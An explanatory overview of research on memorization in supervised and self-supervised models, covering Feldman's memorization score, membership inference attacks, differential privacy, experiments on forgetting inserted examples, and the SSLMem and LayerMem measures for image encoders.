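# CleverHans Lab research on memorization in supervised and self-supervised models

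## Background: what memorization means and who did the work

In machine learning, memorization is the effect that training on a particular example has on a model's behaviour on that example. If an image classifier recognizes an odd photograph of a bus only because that photograph was in its training data, the classifier has memorized it. If the training data include medical records or private messages, memorization may let an outsider with access to the model tell whose data it was trained on. But the same memorization can also make the model more accurate on new data, so removing it may make the model worse.

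Nicolas Papernot leads the CleverHans Lab, which studies the security and privacy of machine learning at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the same city. With collaborators at Google and at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, he has examined which examples models memorize, whether that memorization fades, and what happens when the memorized examples are removed. Former members of the lab later studied where in a network memorized information is stored.

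### The leave-one-out definition

For years researchers used the word "memorization" loosely. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave it an exact meaning for supervised learning, where every training example comes with the correct answer, its label. Take a training algorithm A, a training set S, and one example x with label y. The memorization score of that example is

mem = Pr[model trained on S gives y for x] − Pr[model trained on S without x gives y for x].

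Both terms are probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so two runs on the same data produce different models. If 90% of the models trained with a certain photograph label it correctly, and only 20% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. This is above 0.5, which Feldman offers as a possible threshold for calling a label memorized. An ordinary picture of a cat might have probabilities of 0.99 with it and 0.98 without it, for a score of 0.01, because the model can learn to label it from the other cat pictures.

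Feldman proved that the memorization score, averaged over a training set, almost exactly equals the expected gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, rightly distinguish memorization from overfitting. The gap is an average, so it can't single out any one example, and some memorized examples improve accuracy on new data.

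Applying this definition directly to a dataset of 50,000 examples takes millions of training runs, because each example has to be removed and the model retrained enough times to average out chance. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by training a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the models trained on it with those trained without it, so every run contributes to the score of every example.

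### Why rare examples make memorization useful

Feldman argues against the textbook view that fitting an unusual example makes a model more complicated without helping it on other examples. His argument starts from the make-up of real data. A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations (one species, from one angle, against one background). A few are common, and a great many are rare and form the "long tail". Some subpopulations will appear exactly once in a training set. If the rest of the data give little indication of such a singleton's label, a model can fit it only by memorizing it.

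Whether memorizing the only training example from a subpopulation helps depends on how common that subpopulation is in the world at large. If its frequency is around 1 in n, other members are likely to appear in new data, and the memorized example helps the model get them right. If it is far rarer, new data will hardly ever include another member, so memorizing the example gains almost nothing. Feldman calls the more frequent subpopulations "atypical" and the very rare ones "outliers", though most of the later papers use the two words interchangeably. An algorithm can't tell from a single example which kind of subpopulation it came from, so if it skips all such examples, it loses the useful ones too.

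By Feldman's theorem, a model's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of singletons that the model gets wrong, where τ₁ is in effect the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it has appeared once. Feldman works through a standard long-tailed case, the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and a model that fails to fit them falls short of the optimum by about 7 percentage points. Even a mislabelled singleton may be worth memorizing, since no similar examples show that its label is wrong. Memorizing a mislabelled example can do damage, however, when many similar examples are labelled correctly.

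The theory assumes that a model does poorly on a subpopulation until it has seen a member of it. Feldman and Zhang tested how far this holds for real networks using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About 32% of the training images had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size. The difference is modest, but on the textbook view, removing the memorized images should have hurt accuracy less than removing random ones. Feldman and Zhang found stronger evidence in 1,462 test images, nearly 3% of the test set, on which accuracy depended noticeably on at least one memorized training image of the same class. For 1,298 of these, it depended on a single training image. Memorization mattered much less in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety,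 which also fits the theory.

Later work has mostly built on this account. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes supporting results from language tasks but says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to say that memorized rare features may also help a model handle new combinations of them.

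### Membership inference: evidence of a leak

The standard way to test whether a model leaks its training data is membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given example was in the training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) describe it as a game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. A coin flip decides whether the attacker receives an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker may query the model and must then guess which kind of example it was. A crude attack uses only the loss, which measures how badly the model does on the example, and answers "member" when the loss is low.

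Two rates describe how well an attack does. The true positive rate is the share of members that it correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies as members. Accuracy combines the two and can be very misleading, as Carlini and colleagues show with a hypothetical example. One attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Another has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Their average accuracy is identical, but the first is a serious breach for the people it identifies, while the second is practically useless. The crude loss attack had a similar weakness in practice. On a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 60% accuracy but identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Researchers now usually report the true positive rate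 at a very low false positive rate, as *LeakBoost* (2026) does.

Carlini and colleagues' stronger attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), is closely related to Feldman's definition of memorization. The attacker trains many "shadow models", some with the target example and some without, records how each group behaves on that example, and checks which group the real model resembles more. The attack easily detects examples on which the two groups behave very differently, so strongly memorized examples tend to be the ones it exposes.

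### Differential privacy: a guarantee

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one example can change the outcome of training. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, used, take any two training sets S and S′ that differ by one example, and any set O of possible trained models. The algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

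Pr[A(S) is in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) is in O] + δ.

A smaller ε makes the guarantee stricter, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Models label the earlier photograph correctly 20% of the time without having seen it. If we ignore δ, training on it with ε = 1 can raise that figure to at most 0.2 × 2.72, or about 54%. The same inequality also caps membership inference. At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can have a true positive rate above about 0.27%. At ε = 8 the multiplier is nearly 3,000, so the cap at that false positive rate disappears.

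The usual way to train a network under such a limit is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent takes a small random batch of examples, computes for each one the change to the model's weights that would reduce the error on it (the gradient), and moves the weights by the average. Abadi and colleagues modified this procedure to scale down any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which limits that example's influence, and to add random noise in proportion to that length before moving the weights. They also track the privacy loss across steps to bound the total. For one setting with 10,000 steps, their accounting method certified an ε of about 1.26, a much tighter bound than the 9.34 from the best earlier theorem.

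Clipping and noise usually reduce accuracy, and *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, still describes the loss as often significant. Feldman's theory implies that better engineering will not remove all of the loss, because limiting each example's influence also limits how well a model can fit useful singletons. Accuracy can drop more for small subgroups, because the model has fewer examples of them to learn from.

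A successful attack shows that a model leaks, but a failure means only that this particular attack didn't work. Better attacks have later broken several defences that had no proof behind them. A low measured risk can also change when the rest of the training data changes. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the most exposed examples, retrained, and found that others which had looked safe became exposed. Differential privacy provides a guarantee that covers all attacks, including those not yet invented, and holds even if the attacker has the model's weights and controls the rest of the training data. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) use attacks to measure whether traces of examples fade during training, and they say in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* that their method is no substitute for such a guarantee.

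### Training without labels

Everything so far presupposes labels. Self-supervised learning (SSL) does without them, which lets developers train on huge numbers of images from the internet. Its product is an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its representation, for use in other tasks. Three methods recur in the memorization studies:

- SimCLR trains an encoder to give two altered versions of one image similar representations, and to push the representations of different images apart.
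- DINO drops the comparison with other images and trains two linked networks to agree on altered versions of the same one.
- Masked autoencoders (MAE) hide most of an image, typically 75%, and learn to reconstruct the missing patches.

An augmentation is an altered version of a training image, such as a crop, a recoloured copy or a partly masked copy. All these methods tend to bring the representations of an image's augmentations closer together. The alignment loss measures this closeness as the average distance between an encoder's representations of two random augmentations of the image. Researchers commonly evaluate encoders by linear probing, in which they train a one-layer classifier on an encoder's representations, using labelled data, and measure the classifier's accuracy.

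Feldman's formula does not work for self-supervised learning, because there is no label y and the encoder outputs a list of numbers instead of a class. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* that using each method's own training loss in the formula does not help much either. MAE computes its loss on reconstructed images and SimCLR in an extra projection space, so the losses are not comparable, and neither applies directly to the representations that people later use. An earlier workaround, "Déjà Vu" memorization, compares a crop of a training image with labelled public images, but it requires labels and depends on cropping, which not every method uses. Wang and colleagues still compare training with and without the example, but replace the correct label with alignment loss. They call the resulting score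 SSLMem.

In supervised learning, experimenters can easily create an outlier by giving an image a false label. Self-supervised learning uses no labels, so Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, instead used SSLMem to find the most memorized images.

### Who wrote the papers

Not all of this work came from the CleverHans Lab. The forgetting paper by Jagielski and colleagues (ICLR 2023) came largely from Google. Ten of its eleven authors list Google as an affiliation, including Papernot, who lists only Google. The eleventh, Eric Wallace, lists Berkeley. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (NeurIPS 2022) lists all six of its authors, including Papernot, under Google Research.

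The SSLMem paper (ICLR 2024) lists Muhammad Ahmad Kaleem and Papernot at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and Wenhao Wang, Adam Dziedzic, Michael Backes and Franziska Boenisch at CISPA. A footnote adds that Dziedzic and Boenisch did part of the work while in Toronto. Dziedzic was a postdoctoral fellow under Papernot in the CleverHans Lab from September 2020 to September 2023. According to her CV, Boenisch was a postdoctoral fellow under Papernot at the Vector Institute from August 2022 to August 2023, and an old CleverHans Lab roster lists her as a research intern. Both joined the CISPA faculty in September 2023 and lead the SprintML research group there.

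The localization paper (NeurIPS 2024) is by Wang, Dziedzic, Backes and Boenisch, all at CISPA. Papernot is not an author, but the paper continues the Toronto work, since its method builds on SSLMem and two of its authors had worked under Papernot.

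## Inserting examples during training: do models forget them?

A large model may train on an example once, early on, and then on millions of others before outsiders can access the model. The later updates might overwrite the example's effect on the weights, or the example might have steered training at an early stage, so that its effect could last. Jagielski and colleagues tested which happens by inserting examples into the training data at known times and attacking the models at intervals afterwards.

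Researchers had long studied "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network becomes less accurate on an old task as it learns a new one. But accuracy is a poor guide to privacy. In one ImageNet experiment, a model's accuracy on images inserted during training had settled about 20,000 steps later, as if it had completely forgotten them. A membership inference attack still had a precision of about 70%, meaning that about 70% of the images it labelled as members had been used in training.

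Jagielski and colleagues define forgetting by the success of an attack. A training algorithm (A, α, k)-forgets an example if, k steps after it last uses the example, the privacy attack A has a success rate of at most α. For instance, if a membership inference attack is only 50% accurate, the same as flipping a coin, 10,000 steps after the example was last used, the model has forgotten the example for α = 50% and k = 10,000. An example that the model never memorized counts as forgotten at k = 0. The definition covers only the attack A, whereas differential privacy limits the success of every attack from k = 0 onwards.

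### How the experiments work

Each experiment compares two models, one trained only on ordinary data and one trained on the same data plus a small set of planted examples. Both then continue on ordinary data alone, while the attacker repeatedly tries to tell which model trained on the planted examples. There are two ways of planting them:

- POISON mixes the examples into the data from the start and drops them after a set number of steps. This resembles training a model on sensitive data and then fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on something else.
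- INJECT trains on ordinary data up to a chosen step, updates the model on the planted examples there, and goes back to ordinary data. This resembles a single pass through a huge dataset, in which each example comes up at one moment.

On ImageNet, the two procedures gave similar results when the model trained on each planted image ten times.

For image classifiers, the attack was membership inference. For speech and language models, the experimenters planted canaries, which are artificial examples drawn at random from a large set of possible ones, and measured how easily an attacker could pick out the planted canary. The score is called exposure:

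exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary).

To find the rank, the experimenters sorted all possible canaries by the model's loss, lowest first. Suppose there are 2¹⁴ (16,384) possible canaries. If the planted one has the lowest loss, its rank is 1 and its exposure is 14 − 0 = 14 bits, so an attacker working down the list would guess it first. If its exposure falls to 5.6 bits, its rank is 2^(14 − 5.6) = 2^8.4, and the attacker needs more than 330 guesses. A canary that the model never trained on has a random rank, typically near the middle of the list, for an exposure of about 1 bit. Some canaries are easier to predict than others, so before ranking them, the experimenters subtracted from each canary's loss its average loss under models trained without any canaries.

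### Forgetting in images, speech and text

The ImageNet model was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained for 90 epochs (passes through the data) of about 5,000 steps each. At epoch 50, it trained on a batch of planted images ten times. The attack's precision jumped to nearly perfect, then fell to about 65% over ten epochs. Because the false positive rate was fixed at 10%, a precision of 65% means that the attack still identified nearly a fifth of the planted images, almost twice what guessing would achieve. The attacker also had a copy of the model from just before the insertion, which is unusual.

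For speech, the experimenters used LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading aloud, and made canaries by using a speech synthesizer to read random words. They removed the canaries from the training data after 50,000 steps. Over the next 10,000 steps, the average exposure of canaries repeated 20 times fell from 14.0 to 5.6, which made them over 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, their average exposure was about 2, slightly above the level for canaries the model had never trained on.

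The language model had 110 million parameters and was trained for one pass over C4, a large collection of web text. Its canaries were strings of random tokens (words or pieces of words), each repeated between 1 and 100 times. Their exposure reached only about 2 before returning to the baseline of 1 within 10,000 steps. Because the model had barely memorized the canaries, this is much weaker evidence of forgetting than the speech result.

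### What slows forgetting

Repetition has the largest effect on how long a model remembers an example. On ImageNet, the attack's precision took roughly 20,000 steps to fall below 70% after ten repetitions, but was below 70% within 200 steps after a single repetition. The model also forgot easy images almost at once, but took far longer to forget images that are hard for a fully trained model. An average over all examples can therefore understate the risk to atypical ones.

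The timing of an insertion had a large effect near cuts in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. In the ImageNet training, this rate dropped to a tenth of its previous value at epoch 60. Images inserted just before the cut had ten times as much influence as those that followed, and the attack still had high precision on them 14,000 steps later. The model forgot images inserted just after the cut unusually fast. Jagielski and colleagues suspect that the model is less stable for a while after a cut.

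Otherwise, the learning rate made little difference, and so did momentum, a setting that carries part of each update into later ones. Model size hardly mattered either, except that the largest image model, ResNet-101, seemed to forget hard images more slowly. The point of insertion had no consistent effect. Images inserted at epoch 20 faded sooner than later ones, but epochs 40 and 80 differed little, and the language model showed no clear trend.

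### Why models forget, and when they do not

Some algorithms can retain the effect of an example forever. Jagielski and colleagues demonstrate this with k-means, which sorts data points into k groups, each around a centre. Their data form three clumps on a line, near −1, 0.03 and 1, but the algorithm is limited to two groups, so the middle clump must be grouped with one of the others. The initial training data contain ten points from each outer clump and none from the middle one, which puts the two centres at about −1 and 1. When points from the middle clump arrive, they are slightly closer to the right-hand centre (0.97 away rather than 1.03) and are assigned to that group.

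If one outlier, at −0.01, is added to the initial data, it joins the left group because it is slightly closer to that group's centre, and it pulls the centre to about −0.91. When the middle clump arrives, it is 0.94 from the left-hand centre and 0.97 from the right-hand one, so it also joins the left group. Its points then hold the left-hand centre in place, and more data of the same kind do not change the assignment. In 200 trials, an attacker who looked at the final groups could tell with 97% accuracy whether the outlier had been in the data, and was never wrong when answering that it had.

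This can happen because the k-means problem is non-convex, so training can settle into any of several solutions. Neural networks are also non-convex, but the attacks on them failed to exploit this.

Forgetting also doesn't protect an example from an attacker who can replay the training. An attacker who knows the starting weights, all the other examples and their exact order can run the training with and without the target and see which result matches the real model. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, this attack had 97% accuracy on examples from epoch 5 even after 95 epochs of training. The paper attributes the 3% error to unavoidable randomness in the graphics processors. Few real attackers would know so much, but the result shows that the later updates had not erased the information.

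Mean estimation, a simple task, shows how randomness in later examples can hide an earlier example's influence. The model is a single estimate θ of the data's average, and each example x moves it to (1 − 2η)θ + 2ηx, where η is the learning rate. If two runs differ only in one example, every later step multiplies the gap between them by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.01, the gap shrinks to about 13% of its original size after 100 steps, but it never reaches zero, so an attacker who can replay the training can always detect it. If the later examples are random draws that the attacker doesn't know, they also make θ vary from run to run, and that variation soon becomes much larger than the gap.

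Theorem 1 in the paper makes this precise. Two runs start from the same point, and one takes its first step on an example v, the other on −v. Both then take k steps on random draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with covariance Σ, which describes how widely the data spread. For any η between 0 and 1/2, the Rényi divergence of order α between the two distributions of final models is at most

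(2α/k) · vᵀΣ⁻¹v.

Rényi divergence measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart, and a small value limits the success of any membership inference attack. Here α is a parameter of that measure, not the success rate from the definition of forgetting. The term vᵀΣ⁻¹v is the squared length of v relative to the spread of the data. In one dimension, with a standard deviation of 1 and v = 3, it equals 9. For α = 2, the bound is then 36/k, or 0.36 after 100 steps and 0.036 after 1,000. Doubling v to 6 quadruples the bound, so reaching the same level takes four times as many steps. This fits the experiments, in which the models forgot unusual examples more slowly.

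The bound is usually loose because it must cover very small learning rates. For η = 0.01, the exact expression in the proof gives about 0.026 after 100 steps, while the bound gives 0.36. But a neural network is not a running average, and the authors offer the theorem only as intuition.

Weight decay can cause forgetting, as random data can. Many developers use it during training, and it shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that stronger weight decay made a language model forget repeated test questions faster. However, the model forgot them sooner than the shrinkage alone would predict, and forgetting also occurred without weight decay.

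### Does deliberate noise guarantee forgetting?

DP-SGD adds random noise at every step, so it might guarantee that the influence of early examples fades. The usual privacy calculation assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate model, but developers often release only the last one. Earlier theory had shown that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy in convex problems, where the privacy loss from an example used only at the start falls towards zero as training continues. It was unclear whether the same holds for neural networks.

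Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) tested this in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* with a very strong attacker, who chooses the gradient that a planted example would contribute instead of planting an image. When the attacker inserted that gradient at every step of training on CIFAR-10, the attack on the final model reached the theoretical limit for any attack, so hiding the models from earlier steps gave no extra protection. The attack was weaker when the attacker inserted the gradient only every 5th or 25th step, because noise built up in between.

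They then constructed a worst case, in which the attacker inserts one gradient at the first step and chooses the loss function so that later updates preserve the gradient's effect. When batches were large relative to the noise, the privacy loss did not fall over 25 steps. With small batches, it fell but levelled off above zero. Cebere and colleagues think real data is unlikely to behave like this, but their result rules out a general proof that, for non-convex models, enough further training with DP-SGD will remove all trace of an example.

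### Language models: the answer depends on the test

A language model with 110 million parameters is tiny by 2026 standards. Other researchers have tested larger models, using different measures and getting partly conflicting results.

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, inserted a batch of unseen text into training once and then measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right. This score fell quickly at first, then levelled off at a "forgetting baseline" that was higher for larger models. They concluded that larger models forget less. But the score also counts tokens that a model could have guessed without training on the text, and larger models guess better. Some of the baseline is therefore probably general prediction ability rather than memory, and measuring how much would require a matching model that never trained on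 the batch.

*Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result. The researchers studied complex passages that apparently occurred only once in the training data of Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the real next 64 tokens. Some passages looked forgotten at one point in training, needing more than 50 edits, but later needed fewer than 10, although the model had not trained on them again. The researchers also recovered such passages by adding a little random noise to the weights in each of 200 tries and keeping the best result. This method did not recover passages the model had never seen, and sampling many continuations from the unaltered model did not recover the passages that looked forgotten.

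If this is right, a model that fails to reproduce a passage may still contain it. However, a simpler explanation for some of the cases is that the models may have seen close variants of the passages many times. The paper's examples include an automated message from a help channel and a website disclaimer, which are kinds of text that recur with small changes in wording, and the duplicate filter removed only matches of 30 tokens or more. The hidden passages also had noticeably low loss, so an attack that uses loss might have detected them all along.

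Different attacks can also identify different examples as at risk. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters and found no correlation between how easily an attacker could detect an example and how easily one could extract its text. Forgetting on one measure may therefore be a poor guide to forgetting on the other. A model can also stop producing something without having erased it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning quickly stopped a model from producing certain grammatical patterns, while its internal representations of them lasted far longer, though their experiment concerns general rules, not single examples.

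### Early and late documents

The best evidence on forgetting in larger models comes from experiments that, like INJECT, randomly choose which texts to insert. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted passages, biographies and test questions during different quarters of training. The model that received the insertions only in the first quarter showed no memorization on their tests at the end of training, even though some texts had appeared up to 256 times. The model that received them only in the last quarter memorized more than one that received them throughout.

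Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the decline more finely in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, and inserted documents chosen by coin flip from 7,814 matched pairs. They compared the result with the developer's original run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions. For documents inserted once, the average effect on the model's predictions fell to 39% of its peak after 4,000 to 6,000 updates and to 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These figures are upper limits, because the first measurement came about 500 updates after the insertion on average, when the effect had already begun to fade.

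At the end of training, early and late documents were about equally detectable. The learning rate fell steadily to zero during the run, so early documents had a much larger initial effect on the model than late ones. The earliest documents kept 21% of their peak effect and the latest kept 82%, but the early peak was about four times as high, so the final effects were nearly equal. Testing only the final model would have wrongly suggested that nothing fades.

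The last examples are therefore not always the most exposed. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) found that risk rose steadily towards the end of training when the learning rate was fixed. When the rate declined, risk peaked partway through and then dropped sharply, because the final updates were too small to change the model much.

Even after fading, the remaining traces can reveal what a model was trained on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, examined more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six, they could detect the order of the original training data with very high statistical confidence, because the models still gave slightly higher probabilities to text from later in training. The test needs many examples because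 any single one is too noisy. Banaei and colleagues also found that a collection is easier to detect than a single document. Even with the ideal comparison model, which no real attacker would have, their main attack caught only 3.8% of the documents inserted once, at a false positive rate of 1%. But 13 documents, each paired with a similar one that the model had not seen, were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that it had trained on the collection. Repetition again raised the risk to individual documents, and the attack caught 79% of the papers inserted eight times. The later training that turns such a model into a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect intact, so fine-tuning is not a dependable way to remove it.

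Wei and colleagues recommend that developers put sensitive data early in training, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest concentrating defences on the examples used most recently. Both measures take little effort and probably help, provided the data do not recur and thousands of updates follow before release. Developers also need to check the learning-rate schedule, since it can cancel the benefit. But some examples have to come last, so reordering partly moves the risk from one person's data to another's. It also doesn't guarantee protection for someone whose record is unusual or appears many times, so forgetting cannot replace differential privacy.

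## Measuring what self-supervised encoders memorize, and where

To measure forgetting, researchers attacked models through their losses on labels, speech or text. For encoders trained without labels, Wang and colleagues use SSLMem, which compares the alignment loss of encoders f that trained on an image x with that of encoders g that did not:

SSLMem(x) = E[alignment loss of g on x] − E[alignment loss of f on x].

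E is the average over training runs. A positive score means that training on x brought its augmentations closer together than training on other images would have.

Suppose that f places the augmentations of an ordinary car photograph 0.20 apart on average, and g places them 0.22 apart, a difference of 0.02. For a photograph of a car half buried in snow, the distances are 0.50 under f and 1.10 under g, a difference of 0.60. The snowy photograph is more memorized, even though the ordinary one has the lower alignment loss under f. This is because g learned from similar cars and does almost as well on the ordinary photograph without having seen it. Among real images, too, those with the lowest loss under f were not the most memorized, and highly memorized images had a wide range of losses.

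### Swapping 5,000 images at once

Retraining encoders for every image would take far too much compute, so Wang and colleagues split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Encoders f and g both trained on the same 40,000 images. Encoder f also trained on 5,000 "candidates", the images whose memorization they wanted to measure, and g trained on a different 5,000. They gave g these replacements because an encoder with 10% less data aligned all images worse, which would have inflated every candidate's score. They then divided each difference by the range of differences (the largest minus the smallest). If the range is 1.5, the snowbound car scores 0.60/1.5 = 0.4.

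This shortcut makes the scores of individual images less reliable. If two near-identical pictures are both candidates, g was trained on neither, so each one's score includes the effect of the other, even though removing just one might have changed almost nothing. A replacement image that resembles a candidate lowers that candidate's score. Feldman and Zhang reduced this problem in supervised learning by training thousands of models on different random subsets, but Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments only three times. The average score hardly depended on how many images they swapped: it was 0.337 for 2,500 images, 0.339 for 5,000 and 0.325 for 10,000. This suggests that the average is reliable, but it is much weaker evidence about the score of any one image.

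For an MAE encoder, the candidates averaged 0.307, the shared images −0.001, and the images that only g had seen −0.312, roughly as expected. But 5,000 test images that neither encoder had seen averaged 0.0996, which Wang and colleagues describe as close to 0, although it is nearly a third of the candidates' score. This does not seem to be because f is simply better than g at aligning unfamiliar images, since the images seen only by g should then have averaged about −0.21 rather than −0.312. An average of 0.1 on this scale is therefore weak evidence of memorization, although 0.3 is well above that level.

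### Which encoders and which images

MAE had lower memorization scores than DINO and SimCLR on all four datasets tested, and lower accuracy in linear probing too. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 67.4%, against 76.1% for DINO with the same type of network (memorization score 0.334) and 77.1% for SimCLR (0.339). Larger encoders memorized more. Among SimCLR encoders, the average memorization score rose from 0.315 with 11 million parameters to 0.350 with 69 million. Small gaps between encoders are weak evidence of a real difference, because one extreme image can change the range and therefore every score.

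The MAE encoder's memorization kept rising after its training loss and accuracy levelled off at a few hundred epochs, so memorization is more than a by-product of accuracy. The rise was especially strong for the 10% of images that the encoder memorized most. A developer who tracks only accuracy would see no reason to stop training and would miss the growing risk.

As in supervised learning, atypical images scored highest. The evidence is mostly visual. The top-scoring digits and vehicles look odd, while the low-scoring ones look standard. A plausible explanation is that typical images have similar crops. One car's wheel looks much like another's, so an encoder that has learned to align crops of one car will also align crops of the other. An odd image shares few such crops with other images, so an encoder would learn to align them only by training on that image.

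### Comparison with supervised training

To compare supervised and self-supervised training, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, removed its last layer, and calculated SSLMem on what remained. After 100 epochs the supervised network averaged 0.398, and a DINO encoder with the same architecture averaged 0.314. But the supervised network was far more accurate. When they stopped training it after 10 epochs, at about the accuracy DINO reached after 300, both scored 0.327. So labels don't clearly increase memorization at a given level of accuracy.

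Supervised and self-supervised encoders seem to memorize different images. Wang and colleagues ranked the 5,000 candidates by score and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Rankings from two self-supervised encoders agreed on which of two random candidates was more memorized about 60 to 63% of the time (tau of 0.21 to 0.26). Rankings from a self-supervised and a supervised network agreed about 54 to 56% of the time (0.07 to 0.11), barely above the 50% expected by chance. But rankings from the supervised networks trained for 10 and 100 epochs agreed only 57% of the time (0.13). Labels are therefore not the only thing that changes the ranking, which makes the contrast between paradigms less striking.

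SSLMem and Feldman's definition pick out many of the same images when both are applied to one pair of supervised networks. Their 200 highest-ranked candidates overlapped by 44%, compared with 4% expected by chance.

### Déjà Vu: inferring what was in the picture

In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) asked what someone could learn about a training image from part of its background. They trained a target encoder on one set of ImageNet photographs and a reference encoder on another. They cropped each of the target's training images to a piece of background that did not overlap the main object. They then found the labelled public images whose representations were closest to the crop's, and used the most common label among them as a guess at the object.

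A correct guess is not enough to show memorization, because any encoder trained on enough photographs will associate water with waterbirds. The reference encoder shows how much can be guessed from such general associations alone. For a patch of water from a photograph of a dam, the reference encoder's closest matches were other things found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines. The target encoder's closest matches were all dams, and an image generator that the researchers had trained to turn representations back into pictures also produced dams.

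They tested this at scale with VICReg, another method that trains an encoder to match altered versions of an image. Of the most confident 1% of guesses, nearly 95% were right, far more than with the reference encoder. The reconstructions even distinguished European from American badgers, which ImageNet's labels do not. The effect kept growing after 500 epochs, although the gap between training and test accuracy in linear probing grew little. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 images made almost no difference.

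Wang and colleagues applied both measures to the same types of encoder. The Déjà Vu figures are the share of images counted as memorized.

| Training method | SSLMem, CIFAR-10 | Déjà Vu, CIFAR-10 | SSLMem, ImageNet | Déjà Vu, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.307 | 27.4% | 0.271 | 21.3% |
| DINO | 0.334 | 25.5% | 0.309 | 20.1% |
| VICReg | 0.334 | 25.2% | 0.311 | 20.6% |

MAE ranks highest on Déjà Vu and lowest on SSLMem. Wang and colleagues suspect that MAE, which has to fill in hidden patches, learns especially strong links between backgrounds and objects. They may be right, but the Déjà Vu gaps are about two percentage points or less, not much more than the variation between runs. The disagreement over supervised training is harder to dismiss. Meehan and colleagues found little Déjà Vu memorization in a supervised network, while a supervised network had the highest average SSLMem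 score. The experiments used different datasets, but the two scores also measure different properties, since an encoder can place augmentations of an image close together without linking the image's background to its main object.

Of the two, only Déjà Vu directly demonstrates a privacy leak. It uses part of a picture to recover something that part does not show. SSLMem uses the whole picture to measure how much training on it changed the encoder. An attacker might be able to exploit that change, and an existing membership inference attack on encoders looks for unusually close augmentations, but a high SSLMem score does not show that an attack will succeed. Most of the Déjà Vu tests, however, used the output of the projector, a small extra network that developers often discard after training. Without the projector, the leak shrank drastically for VICReg but only slightly for SimCLR.

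### LayerMem: following memorization through the layers

In the localization paper, Wang and colleagues applied the same comparison to the output of each layer in turn. For each image, they calculated

(alignment loss of g − alignment loss of f) / (alignment loss of g + alignment loss of f),

and LayerMem is the average of this over a set of training images. The snowbound car would score 0.60/1.60 = 0.375 here, against 0.4 under the earlier method. The ordinary car would score 0.02/0.42, or about 0.05, against 0.013. The two papers' scores are therefore on different scales, and nobody should compare them directly.

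In ResNet9, a small image network trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, LayerMem rose from 0.091 in layer 1 to 0.308 in layer 8. Each layer builds on the ones before it, so Wang and colleagues also calculated the increase from one layer to the next. The increases were nearly even, between 0.027 and 0.034. Layer 6 had the largest, but only by 0.002, and layer 8 had the largest with a different distance measure. For the 50 most memorized images, the score rose from 0.144 to 0.817, again with sizeable increases in every layer.

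The most memorized images varied by layer. Layers 1 and 8 shared only 16 of their 100 most memorized images, while layers 7 and 8 shared 94. The small overlap between layers 1 and 8 is unlikely to be just noise, because retraining from different starting weights left 73 of the top 100 unchanged in layer 1 and 90 in layer 8.

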